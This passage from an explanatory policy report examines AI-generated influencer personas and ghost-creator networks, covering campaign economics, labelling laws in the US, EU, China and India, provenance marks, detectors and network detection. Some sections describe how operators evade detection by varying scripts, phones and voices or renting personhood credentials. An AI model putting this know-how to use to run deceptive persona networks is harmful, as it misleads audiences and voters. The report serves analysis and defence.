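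Paying $26 for a real person's face made the persona more believable and harder to detect. According to TNW, Riddance's researchers wrote in their report on the network that AI video models still struggle to produce a person talking convincingly to the camera. YouTube also labels AI-generated video automatically, and a filmed actor doesn't trigger the label.

AI-written scripts aren't essential. In 2020, investigators found YouTube channels where voice actors read text copied from fringe political websites, according to Global News. Digiday's *WTF is a ghost creator?* notes that some marketers have used ghost creators for years. Language models mainly make it faster to produce new material for such channels. Chan said his system, with "heavy emphasis on the AI part", created an average of two channels a day.

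The political opinions could be changed too. An actor known as "Felmon" attacked Trump on one channel, where one video got about 129,000 views. After that channel's popularity declined, he reappeared on another, criticising Democrats. Chan denies any connection with the second channel. He told Tani that Virelox took no money from campaigns or political groups, but after YouTube removed the network he presented himself as an ideological opponent of "hypocritical socialists", according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026).

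None of this measures persuasion. Analytics for the Victoria Foster channel showed that 80% of viewers were over 55. If they also regularly watched right-leaning channels, as many of the commenters did, most would already have believed that Democrats were bad for business.

### From views to votes

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the effect of each view. Suppose an operator runs 300 accounts, publishes 30 posts on each and pays $2 per post:

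300 × 30 × $2 = $18,000

If each of the 9,000 posts gets 2,000 views, the campaign gets 18 million views. The number of votes it changes depends on how many views it takes to change one vote.

| Views needed to change one vote | Votes changed | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,800 | $10 |
| 100,000 | 180 | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | 18 | $1,000 |

On the first line's figures, the campaign is cheap and could decide a close local race if the voters live where the race is held, but on the last line's figures it is a waste of money in almost any election. Hiring actors at $26 a video would bring the cost of the same 9,000 posts to $234,000, and each vote would cost 13 times as much.

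The assumption about views is uncertain but plausible, since the network aimed at Canada averaged about 6,900 plays per video. Nobody has measured how many views an AI-run persona needs to gain one vote, but the five-month experiment with human creators gives a rough upper limit on how persuasive such personas could be. If watching 65 videos by political creators made people three percentage points more likely to vote for Harris, that would be one vote for about every 2,200 views. Those viewers were paid for their attention to real people they had followed for months, so someone scrolling past an avatar would probably be affected much less.

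Researchers would struggle to measure effects this small. Suppose each participant sees ten posts, and one view in 10,000 changes a vote in a candidate's favor. Support for the candidate would rise by 0.1 percentage points. In an evenly split race, a simple experiment would need about 3.9 million people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If only one view in a million changes a vote, the experiment would need about 39 billion people per group, several times the world's population.

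The same 18 million views might not create much of a false consensus. If they fell at random across 100 million users, only about 1.4% of those users would see two or more of the posts. In practice, the platform would show more of the posts to people who had already watched one. Those people would see what looked like a crowd, but many of them would already have agreed with it.

A seller faces far less uncertainty. The campaign breaks even at $1 per 1,000 views, and the seller will know within days whether it earns that much. Harry Chang says his supplement video earned about $52 per 1,000 views. That video was an unusual hit, but about a fiftieth of that rate would cover the campaign's cost.

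### What scale cannot buy

An operator can buy posts in bulk, but people have limited time to watch them, so even a large campaign can fail badly. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), DiResta warns that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*". The paper includes an example from before the generative AI boom, in which six networks that Twitter linked to China and Iran published 705,864 tweets about the 2022 US midterms. Of those tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes.

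The number of accounts can also mislead. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy, the subject that drew attention to the announcement.

AI-written posts may do better than the tweets of 2022, but they will have to compete with everyone else's. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that when feeds fill with AI-written posts, people and ranking systems may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would favour established characters such as Lu and Miquela over hundreds of new ones.

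Operators also depend on ranking systems they don't control. Chan claimed that if 26 accounts posted the same hashtag within ten minutes, YouTube's algorithm would treat it as breaking news. He said he had tested this nine times. He was selling the ability to go viral, so his claim needs checking. Even if it was true, YouTube could change its system at any time. He also wrote that he had lost 95% of his channels in January.

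He could replace the channels quickly, at two new ones a day, but he couldn't replace the time viewers had spent getting to know the old ones. Petrina told Digiday that creator marketing works because audiences believe a real person is making a real judgement. The Dutch experiment suggests that people can also become attached to a persona they think is artificial, but that took a month of regular posts. An operator who treats accounts as disposable gives up much of the advantage of having a persona.

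Running many accounts can partly make up for this. If a platform removed 10% of an operator's accounts each month at random, about 85 out of 300 would remain after a year, and each could have built up a loyal following. But removals are unlikely to be random, because accounts that share phones, scripts or payment details can disappear together, as Chan's apparently did.

Running more accounts also creates more chances to make mistakes. The ghost creators used the same piano music, and William's list of links led to Felmon's channel. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to avoid such errors by varying their faces, slang and posting times. A common purpose is harder to disguise, because personas have to promote the same claim at around the same time to look like a consensus, and detection systems search for that kind of coordination. But genuine protest movements behave similarly, so a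 platform that removes every suspicious cluster will sometimes silence real people.

Researchers may also be underestimating what a careful operator can do. The networks they know about include some that repeated a typing error or linked to the wrong profile. A network that avoided these mistakes might have gone undetected.

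## What do laws and platform rules require?

An operator who hides that a persona is artificial may be breaking the law, depending on what the persona does and who sees it. US federal rules apply mainly when the persona sells something. The European Union and China require labels on realistic AI-generated videos even when the videos sell nothing, and both also regulate AI systems that chat with people. Most of these duties took effect in 2025 or 2026, so regulators have had little time to enforce them.

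### Endorsements under US federal law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising in the United States, holds virtual influencers to much the same standards as human ones. Under its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), in effect since 26 July 2023, an endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". This includes a virtual influencer who appears to give an opinion about a product.

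The Guides require the operator to disclose any payment or other connection to the seller that the audience would not expect, but they do not require the operator to label the persona as artificial. Online, the disclosure must be unavoidable. In one FTC example, an influencer who is paid to promote a vitamin product discloses this only on a profile page, which is not enough because people who see the posts could easily miss it. A platform's built-in disclosure tool can also be inadequate, for example if it shows small white text on a light background for five seconds.

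Two other requirements are harder for a persona without a body to meet. If an advertisement implies that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must have used it. Adding #ad to "I drink this every morning" doesn't make the claim true. An advertisement is also deceptive if it shows someone other than the actual endorser and the picture misrepresents something that matters to buyers. The FTC's Federal Register notice, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), gives the example of an endorser's complexion in an acne advertisement. By the same reasoning, an operator probably couldn't use AI-generated muscles to advertise a muscle-building supplement.

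Some virtual characters are spokespersons rather than endorsers. An announcer who praises a painkiller on the manufacturer's behalf, without claiming any personal experience or opinion, is only a spokesperson. Nolan applies this exception to virtual identities in *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers*. If Magazine Luiza advertised to Americans, its character Lu do Magalu would probably qualify because the name identifies the retailer, as long as the character didn't claim to have tried the products.

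When a virtual influencer's endorsement is deceptive, the FTC can pursue the advertiser, the operator and any agency that knew or should have known about the deception. The FTC expects advertisers to monitor their endorsers, and it disagreed with a commenter on the Guides who called this unreasonable. A supplement brand may therefore be liable even if independent promoters invented the doctors in its videos.

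The Guides explain how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive practices and are not themselves binding, but a separate rule on consumer reviews and testimonials is. The rule took effect in October 2024 and prohibits fake reviews and reviews that misrepresent someone's experience of a product, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. A testimonial from an invented customer would probably violate it. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains that the FTC can take violators straight to federal court. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation in December 2025, according to Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025).

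The FTC took its first public enforcement step under this rule on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gave recipients five business days to identify the person responsible and describe how they would comply. The letters were not findings of liability. Venable considers them particularly significant for supplement, wellness and beauty companies, which rely heavily on reviews and influencers.

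### New York's label for synthetic performers

New York requires the identity disclosure that the federal Guides do not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S8420A on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), anyone who deals in a product or service and creates an advertisement for it must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. According to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), the duty applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone.

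A synthetic performer is a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performance but isn't recognisable as any real performer. The advertiser can make it with generative AI "or a software algorithm", so the definition could cover a computer-drawn model such as Shudu as well as the AI-generated Aitana López. The definition doesn't cover a recognisable copy of a real influencer's face, but New York's laws on the use of a person's likeness may apply.

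The law exempts audio advertisements and those that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. It also exempts advertisements for films, games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the same way in the work itself. Newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services are not liable for advertisements they carry. The law does not change the federal protection for online platforms.

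For one successful video, the penalty is small. A $1,000 penalty would take about 1.5% of the $67,420 that Harry Chang says his supplement video earned him, and a $5,000 penalty about 7%. The total could be far higher for a company that publishes in bulk. If each advertisement counted as a separate violation, 3,000 unlabelled ones would cost:

$1,000 + (2,999 × $5,000) = $14,996,000

New York's synthetic performer law does not specify how to count violations. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law also gives private individuals no express right to sue, so enforcement would probably fall to the state's attorney general.

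### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Three of its duties matter for synthetic personas:

- **Chatbots:** companies that provide AI systems for talking to people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI.
- **Hidden marks:** companies that provide image, video, audio or text generators must put machine-readable marks in the output.
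- **Visible labels:** people and organisations that use AI professionally, whom the Act calls deployers, must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Lawmakers postponed only the requirement for hidden marks, and only for systems already on the market on 2 August. That extension ended on 2 December 2026.

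The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, and count realistic AI personas as persons. Under this interpretation, the definition can cover Aitana López, even though she is not a copy of any existing person.

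The Commission reads the word "existing" in the Act to cover people who never existed, arguing that this serves the law's purpose because a convincing invented person can deceive people too. An operator could reply that lawmakers chose the word and the Commission has stretched it. The Commission's reading fits the Act's aims better than the operator's but departs from the word's ordinary meaning. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

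The Commission published the English text of the guidelines on 20 July. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The translations are on the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November. The duties in the Act did not depend on this timetable.

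Under the guidelines, an operator may have to label a character even without intending to deceive anyone. This applies even if most viewers would spot the fake, as long as a foreseeable part of the audience, such as children or older people, would not. Jessica Foster's impossible mixture of military insignia would therefore be a poor defence for leaving her unlabelled. An obviously unreal character needs no label, such as the Commission's example of mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement. A lifelike character that artists draw without AI also falls outside Article 50.

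The label must be noticeable the first time each person sees a post, so a disclosure in the profile, like Mia Zelu's, would probably not be enough. The rule is lighter for "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional works, whose creators must still disclose the deepfake but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission says this lighter rule doesn't cover a video of a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product if the video focuses solely on what the product does.

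People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label their deepfakes, even if they post them on social media. Regularly earning money from the activity makes it professional. Operators outside the EU are covered if they expect people in the EU to see their posts, and posting deepfakes on the open internet counts as expecting this. In principle, the duty applies to someone like Sam, the Indian student behind Emily Hart, although an authority would first have to identify him.

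The duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI falls on whoever provides the system, not on everyone who uses it. An operator who develops a chatbot and runs it under their own name is a provider. The European Commission recommends telling people at the start and wants the system to say so again whenever someone asks. It expects reminders when people might become emotionally attached or seek health advice. AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. The duty doesn't apply if a person properly reviews and sends each reply.

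Reed Smith's *Always read the label* warns that a missing label could also be a misleading omission under EU consumer law, particularly in influencer marketing.

### China and India

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI-generated images, audio and video to carry both a visible label and a label in the file's metadata, according to Rijo. Like the EU's rules, they apply even to content that isn't advertising.

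Livestream shopping has stricter rules. Yicai's *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* puts the industry's sales at more than 4.5 trillion yuan a year. The *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025), or Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Livestream E-Commerce, took effect on 1 February 2026. An operator who uses an AI-generated host must keep reminding viewers that the host is AI-generated, and is responsible if it breaks the law. The stream must also continuously show the real seller's name, address and contact details, or a link to them. Viewers can therefore find out whose interests the host serves, which they could not learn from an AI label alone.

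If no other law sets a penalty for a missing label, the market regulator first orders the operator to correct it. Operators who refuse or commit serious violations face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000).

A third set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI companions. The rules apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service and other task-oriented uses, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI, as Hong Kong China News Agency reports in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). They must also send a reminder to anyone who uses the service for more than two hours without a break, and show pop-up warnings to users who seem dependent on it. An influencer whose AI answers messages about loneliness every night might come under these rules,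 while one that only answers questions about delivery would not.

China has also proposed rules for digital humans. According to Li's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (2026), the draft defines them as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour using technologies such as computer graphics. The draft could therefore cover characters that artists make without AI. Mondaq expects it to apply to brands as well as AI developers. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists no final version.

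Chinese regulators have acted against misleading uses of AI. In autumn 2025, Beijing's market regulator handled its first case of an advertiser using AI to forge images of celebrities, according to the September and October issue of Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). The next issue of *China TMT* (2025) describes a campaign by the internet regulator against missing labels and AI impersonation in livestreams. In February 2026, the social media platform RedNote announced that it would label unmarked AI content and restrict its distribution, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) found that enforcement had intensified by October, largely because of the labelling rules. The cases Bird & Bird describes involve copies of real public figures, so they don't show how strictly regulators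 treat invented people.

India's rule for virtual influencers predates all of these. Guidelines from the Advertising Standards Council of India, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, took effect on 14 June 2021. They require a virtual influencer to "disclose to consumers that they are not interacting with a ...", according to Rijo. The wording doesn't mention AI, so it covers computer-drawn characters too. The guidelines are an industry code, not a statute, and carry no fine like New York's.

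### What the platforms ask for

The three largest platforms for virtual influencers rely on operators to disclose their use of AI. Rijo reports that, as of October 2026, Instagram asks them to switch on an "AI-generated profile" setting. TikTok asks for an AI label on each realistic post, and YouTube has an "altered content" setting for each video. TikTok and YouTube also add some labels automatically, though TikTok missed nearly all of the Canadian network's videos.

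An operator who follows a platform's rules may still break the law. Instagram's disclosure setting applies to the whole profile, while the EU requires the disclosure to be visible when people first come across a post. Whether the setting is enough depends on how prominently Instagram displays the label in the feed. The European Commission allows operators to rely on a platform's labelling tool only if it produces a clear label. Platforms that merely carry other people's posts have no labelling duty under Article 50. The EU's Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and one measure it lists is prominently labelling deceptive images, whether or not AI made them.

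Among subscription sites, OnlyFans admits only verified human creators, while Fanvue allows AI creators and labels them. The Jessica Foster case suggests that OnlyFans' check doesn't guarantee that the face subscribers see belongs to the verified adult.

Fanvue's label describes content as "generated or enhanced", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so a subscriber can't tell from it whether a woman is invented or is real with retouched photographs. Foster's Fanvue profile also included a request for patience with replies "since i am not a robot". If a chatbot was writing those replies, that statement contradicted the label on the same page.

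### One persona, four acts

Suppose a self-employed operator creates Maya, a lifelike AI-generated fitness coach, and doesn't label the account. Maya posts workout videos and promotes a supplement for commission, claiming to drink it every day. The operator has built a chatbot that answers followers' messages as Maya. Before an election, Maya also praises a candidate in a video, though nobody has paid for this.

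The table shows what each set of rules would probably require if Maya had followers in all these places.

| What Maya does | FTC | New York | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts a workout video that sells nothing | Nothing | Nothing | AI label | AI label | Nothing, unless it is advertising |
| Promotes the supplement | Disclosure of the commission; no false claim of use | AI label | AI label | AI label, shown continuously on a livestream | Disclosure that Maya isn't human |
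| Chats with followers | Disclosure only if Maya promotes a product | Nothing | Chatbot must identify itself | Chatbot must identify itself if the chats are sustained and emotional | Unclear |
| Praises the candidate unpaid | Nothing | Nothing | AI label | AI label | Nothing |

The supplement video is the riskiest for the operator. Disclosing the commission would satisfy one federal requirement, but Maya's claim that she drinks the supplement would still be false. The operator would have to remove that claim to comply with FTC rules and add an AI label to comply with New York law. In the EU, an AI-written caption about the supplement's health benefits might also need a label, because the European Commission treats public health as a matter of public interest.

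The largest gap is for the political video, which neither the FTC's Guides nor New York's law covers because Maya isn't selling anything in it. The FTC's position on fake followers has a similar limit. It considers buying them to impress a client or customer deceptive, but it has no authority over buying them for vanity or other non-commercial purposes. An operator could therefore face action for inflating Maya's following to win a supplement contract, but not for doing it only to make a candidate look popular. TikTok and YouTube still ask for labels on realistic AI videos about politics, so their rules are broader here than the Guides or New York's law.

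In the EU, the political video needs a label mainly because Maya's account earns money. If the operator published it on a separate account that earned nothing, the exemption for personal use might apply. Even someone running 50 unpaid personas to support a candidate could argue that it was a hobby. The companies that made the AI tools would still have to add marks, but viewers wouldn't see them.

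A label also wouldn't tell viewers who created Maya. China requires livestream sellers to identify themselves, and the EU expects AI agents to disclose whom they represent, but neither rule covers an ordinary political video. None of these laws limits how many personas an operator can run. An operator could label 300 of them, have them all praise the same candidate and still comply with Article 50, although a platform might remove them as spam.

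### Free speech, fiction and vague wording

Compulsory labels raise the strongest free-speech objections when the subject is politics. The persona may be a satirist's invention, or someone may be using it to express an unpopular opinion anonymously. New York's law covers only advertisements for products and services. It would be harder to defend if it also covered unpaid political posts, because American courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising. The law's sponsors had wider concerns than advertising, and warned in the bill's justification, quoted by the law firm MSK, that synthetic performers contribute to "a false news narrative".

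An operator could label a video to tell viewers that the woman in it doesn't exist, and still remain anonymous. That addresses the concern about anonymity, but not the concerns that a label may drive viewers away or that a government might enforce the rule mainly against its critics.

The European Commission says the lighter labelling regime is only for works whose fictional nature is evident to the audience. Operators could argue that a virtual influencer is fiction and, like a novel, shouldn't need repeated reminders that its character isn't real. Aitana's team does plan each week's events much as a scriptwriter would, but a realistic picture of a weekend in Madrid looks like any other influencer's post. The ordinary labelling rule also applies to works that are both creative and informative.

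New York's exemption for expressive works covers an advertisement for a film or game, but not one that a fictional character presents. Maya's operator couldn't avoid the law by calling the supplement video an episode in Maya's life story.

One commenter told the FTC that the phrase "appear to be an individual" was ambiguous and that the agency should refer to virtual influencers if it meant them. The FTC answered that it also wanted to cover non-existent organisations that give endorsements and people who write fake reviews. The broader wording is sensible because an operator could otherwise avoid the rule by calling a persona a "customer" or "reviewer".

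Another commenter called it insulting to judge advertisements aimed at older people by whether those with poorer sight, hearing or memory would understand the disclosure. The FTC replied that it was assuming only that some older people had these difficulties, not all. This matters for sellers like Chang, who advises others to match the avatar's age to the buyer's, because a disclosure that a 25-year-old would notice may be inadequate in a video aimed at 75-year-olds.

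Neumann (2026) writes in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* that several of the law's provisions remain open to interpretation. For instance, the law requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers "conspicuously" but doesn't define the word. In August 2025, before the law existed, the fashion brand Guess ran an advertisement in *Vogue* that disclosed its use of an AI-generated model only in small print, according to Rijo. Advertisers can't be sure whether a similar disclosure would now be enough.

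It is also unclear whether someone who earns commission on another company's supplement "deals in" that product. If they don't, the law might not cover independent promoters like Chang. The supplement company clearly deals in the product, but it could argue that it didn't create the video or know that the woman in it was synthetic.

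## Which safeguards would reduce the harm?

An operator can use a synthetic persona to mislead people in four ways:

- about who is speaking, as when a student in India wrote to lonely men as Emily Hart, a nurse from Buffalo
- about selling, as when a promoter earns commission on a supplement and doesn't disclose it
- about facts, as when the network aimed at Canada invented an ultimatum from Trump
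- about how many people agree, as when hundreds of TikTok accounts repeated the same pro-Trump lines.

Each kind of deception can happen without the others, so a safeguard that prevents one may do nothing about the other three. A human influencer can hide a payment without misleading anyone about being human. A chatbot that identifies itself as AI can still invent a statistic. Three hundred openly labelled personas could give only accurate facts and still make a rare opinion look common.

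### Do labels change what people believe?

An AI label tells people they are dealing with an AI, but it may not make them harder to persuade. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Each person read one message that an OpenAI model had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told a third group nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

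Support moved by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no detectable difference. The change was 0.11 points larger with the label than without it (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would remove less than a fifth of the message's effect. About 95% of those shown the label believed AI was the author, so people had noticed it. They also found the message as accurate as the other groups did, and were as willing to share it.

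Older people were a possible exception. Their views moved about 3 points less when they thought an AI, rather than a human expert, had written the message. This could matter where supplement sellers aim avatars at older buyers, but the result comes from one of several subgroups, and the study compared the AI label with a false human label rather than with no label.

The experiment is weaker evidence about personas. Its messages were factual arguments with no face or life story attached, the researchers had corrected any errors in them, and the label described the AI as an expert. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label would reduce persuasion more for personal, human-sounding appeals, which are what most personas post. Participants also had to read the message. In a feed, a label can put people off before they read the argument, as the drop in link clicks in the field experiment on 1.8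 million consumers suggests.

Other studies have found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when they learned that AI had written them. But when messages matched the reader's personality, disclosure made little difference. The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Someone can rate an argument lower because of its author and still change their mind after reading it.

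Labels can also hurt honest users. Wu and colleagues' model predicts that creators as a group lose income under compulsory disclosure, even when the platform gains. Julie Sweet, of the American trade association for political consultants, raised a similar concern, saying that disclaimers can make honest advertisements look untrustworthy, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). The association wants federal rules that require labels only on "deceptive" AI content. That would spare honest advertisers, but somebody would have to decide what is deceptive, and the operators with the most to hide would be the least likely to disclose it voluntarily.

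### Marks inside the file

If operators won't label their posts, platforms can try to label them using provenance data, a record of how a file was made. The main industry standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An image generator attaches a digitally signed record to each picture, and the signature lets software detect tampering. When someone uploads the picture, the platform can read the record and show a label. Some companies also use a watermark, a hidden pattern in the picture itself that can remain after someone deletes the record.

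Each step in this chain can fail. In March 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that Meta didn't seem to attach C2PA records to pictures from its own generator, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta used a different kind of tag. According to IPTC, the standards body behind that tag, Instagram recognised some of these pictures as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

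Platforms can also discard the record. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms, and all eight removed the marker, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, in the video's description. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA project, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

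Indicator's two audits give the best measurements of how often platforms label AI content. In October 2025 it reported on 516 AI-generated posts that it had published on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only what people had made with its own tool. For the March 2026 audit, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The platforms labelled these shares:

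| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. But these were easy cases, because the pictures came from large companies that have promised to mark their output. Operators can choose tools that add no mark. TikTok labelled only 4% of the Canadian network's altered videos, compared with a third in the audit.

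Users may also miss a label the platform has applied. AI Forensics found that Instagram's label didn't appear on the web version and was often behind a second click in the app. A label added late is little better, because many people may have already seen the video. The Star (2025) reported that an unlabelled TikTok video with an imitation of Trump's voice drew more than 3 million views within days.

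People who suspect that a picture is AI-generated can try to check it with a detector. Since 2 August 2026, California has required large AI companies to provide a free public detector for their own output. That month, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies and found them for only six. Only one of the six companies had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. More companies may comply now, since the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight reports that many have introduced detectors in recent months.

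Even perfect detectors would be awkward to use. California doesn't require one company's marks to be readable by another's tool, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Someone who wanted to know whether Jessica Foster's face was AI-generated would have to try one detector after another, and a negative result from all of them could just mean that the operator used a generator none of them covers.

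Many people will instead ask a chatbot whether content is AI-generated. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots weren't looking for the marks that California requires. In a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, ChatGPT missed 92% of fake videos made with OpenAI's own video generator, according to The Decoder. When the visible watermark was intact, ChatGPT missed 7.5%, Grok 30% and Gemini none. NewsGuard also found that the three chatbots rarely told users they couldn't detect AI content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests.

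Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors of AI-written text as they stood in June 2026. The Decoder reported that they caught plain AI text almost every time but missed up to one passage in five when a model had imitated a particular author's style. An operator who gives each persona its own voice may therefore avoid some detection without trying to. Epoch AI didn't test paraphrasing or editing by hand, which could hide more AI text.

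Provenance data can't reveal who controls an account. A stolen photograph of a Danish influencer carries no AI mark, and neither does a video of an actor paid $26 to read a script. Labels also pose a risk to honest users, because a photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post could get the same label as someone who used it to invent a soldier.

### When some posts have labels and others don't

People who get used to AI labels may assume that anything without one is real. That assumption is more reasonable when the platform labels a larger share of AI posts. Suppose a feed contains 300 realistic videos, 60 of them AI-generated, and the platform never labels a real one by mistake.

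| Share of AI videos labelled | AI videos left unlabelled | Chance that an unlabelled video is AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 300 | 20% |
| One third | 40 of 280 | 14% |
| 95% | 3 of 243 | 1% |

At TikTok's labeling rate in the March audit, a missing label is only weak evidence that a video is real. If 95% of fakes were labeled, it would be strong evidence, so the three fakes that still got through would be more believable than any of the 60 were before. The public would still be better off, but the change would reward the operators who are best at evading detection.

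It is uncertain whether people take a missing label as a sign that a persona is a real person. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of news labels modelled on nutrition labels, in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility. But those labels described how trustworthy the news was, not whether a person existed. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. They saw only one message, so they had no reason to think a missing label meant anything. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to show one group a feed that mixes labelled and unlabelled personas and another group a feed with no labels, then compare how much each group trusts the unlabelled personas.

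Honest speakers can also label themselves as human, though operators of synthetic personas can falsely use the same label. Raw Story reported that James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, ran an advertisement titled "Made by humans, not AI".

### Checking who runs the account

Platforms could check accounts as well as posts. They might verify that a human controls an account, or identify the person or company responsible for it. The two checks address different harms.

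Checking that a human runs each account could make false agreement harder to create if each person were allowed only a few accounts. It wouldn't have stopped Emily Hart, because Sam, a real person, ran the account, and Jessica Foster had an OnlyFans page despite the site's identity checks. A paid badge is no substitute for a human check, since some of the fake pro-Trump accounts on X had a blue tick.

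Requiring every user to show a passport would threaten privacy, because platforms would hold a list linking names to opinions, which hackers could steal and governments could demand. Whistleblowers and people hiding from violent partners have good reasons to stay anonymous. Some people also have no passport to show.

One proposed safeguard is a personhood credential. A trusted issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and stores one on that person's phone. When the person opens an account, the phone sends the platform a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. The platform also receives a code that is the same each time that person uses that platform but different everywhere else. The platform can therefore count the person's accounts without learning their name or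 following them to other sites.

An operator could respond by renting other people's credentials. If a platform allowed three accounts per person, an operator who wanted 300 accounts would need 100 people. At $50 each, that would cost $5,000, compared with $18,000 for the posts in the earlier 300-account example. A government could easily afford this. The limit would help the platform more after it caught the network, because it could ban those 100 people's codes, and the operator would have to find 100 new people instead of 300 new email addresses.

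The credential also leaves some privacy problems unsolved. An issuer could deny credentials to its critics, and people who lose their phones or lack documents could lose the ability to speak online. Followers also wouldn't learn from the credential that Emily isn't a nurse.

A narrower rule would require platforms to identify an account's operator only when the account earns money or pays to promote its posts. Platforms already need bank details to pay a creator, so this would collect less new information, and an anonymous satirist who does neither would be exempt. If platforms also showed the operator's name publicly, as China requires for livestream sellers, buyers would know whose interests the persona serves. An operator could still hide behind a shell company, but investigators would have a record to start from.

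I expect any of these checks to work better than a blue tick, but the evidence so far comes only from weak checks, which failed.

### Finding coordinated networks

Investigators can look for networks of accounts without deciding whether any single face is real. They connect accounts that share a phone, an internet address, a payment method or a script, and examine the resulting clusters. This directly targets false agreement, and it works whether the accounts use human actors, stolen photographs or AI-generated faces. It doesn't help much against someone like Sam, who needed only one successful account.

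Nobody can calculate how often platforms succeed, because the networks they miss don't appear in their reports. Researchers could estimate the total by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 300 accounts and another, working separately, finds 60, of which 45 are also on the first team's list. The first team has found 45 of the second team's 60, or three quarters, so the total is probably about 400:

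300 × 60 / 45 = 400

The published counts of pro-Trump avatars can't be used to estimate a total this way because the later teams reported only accounts that the New York Times had missed. The method also gives too low a total when both teams find the same careless operators. Platforms could get a more direct figure by letting auditors plant test networks and counting how many the platforms catch, much as Indicator does with labels.

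Operators can respond by giving each account its own phone, script and schedule, which makes detection harder but also makes the network more expensive to run. Doublespeed already uses more than 1,000 phones.

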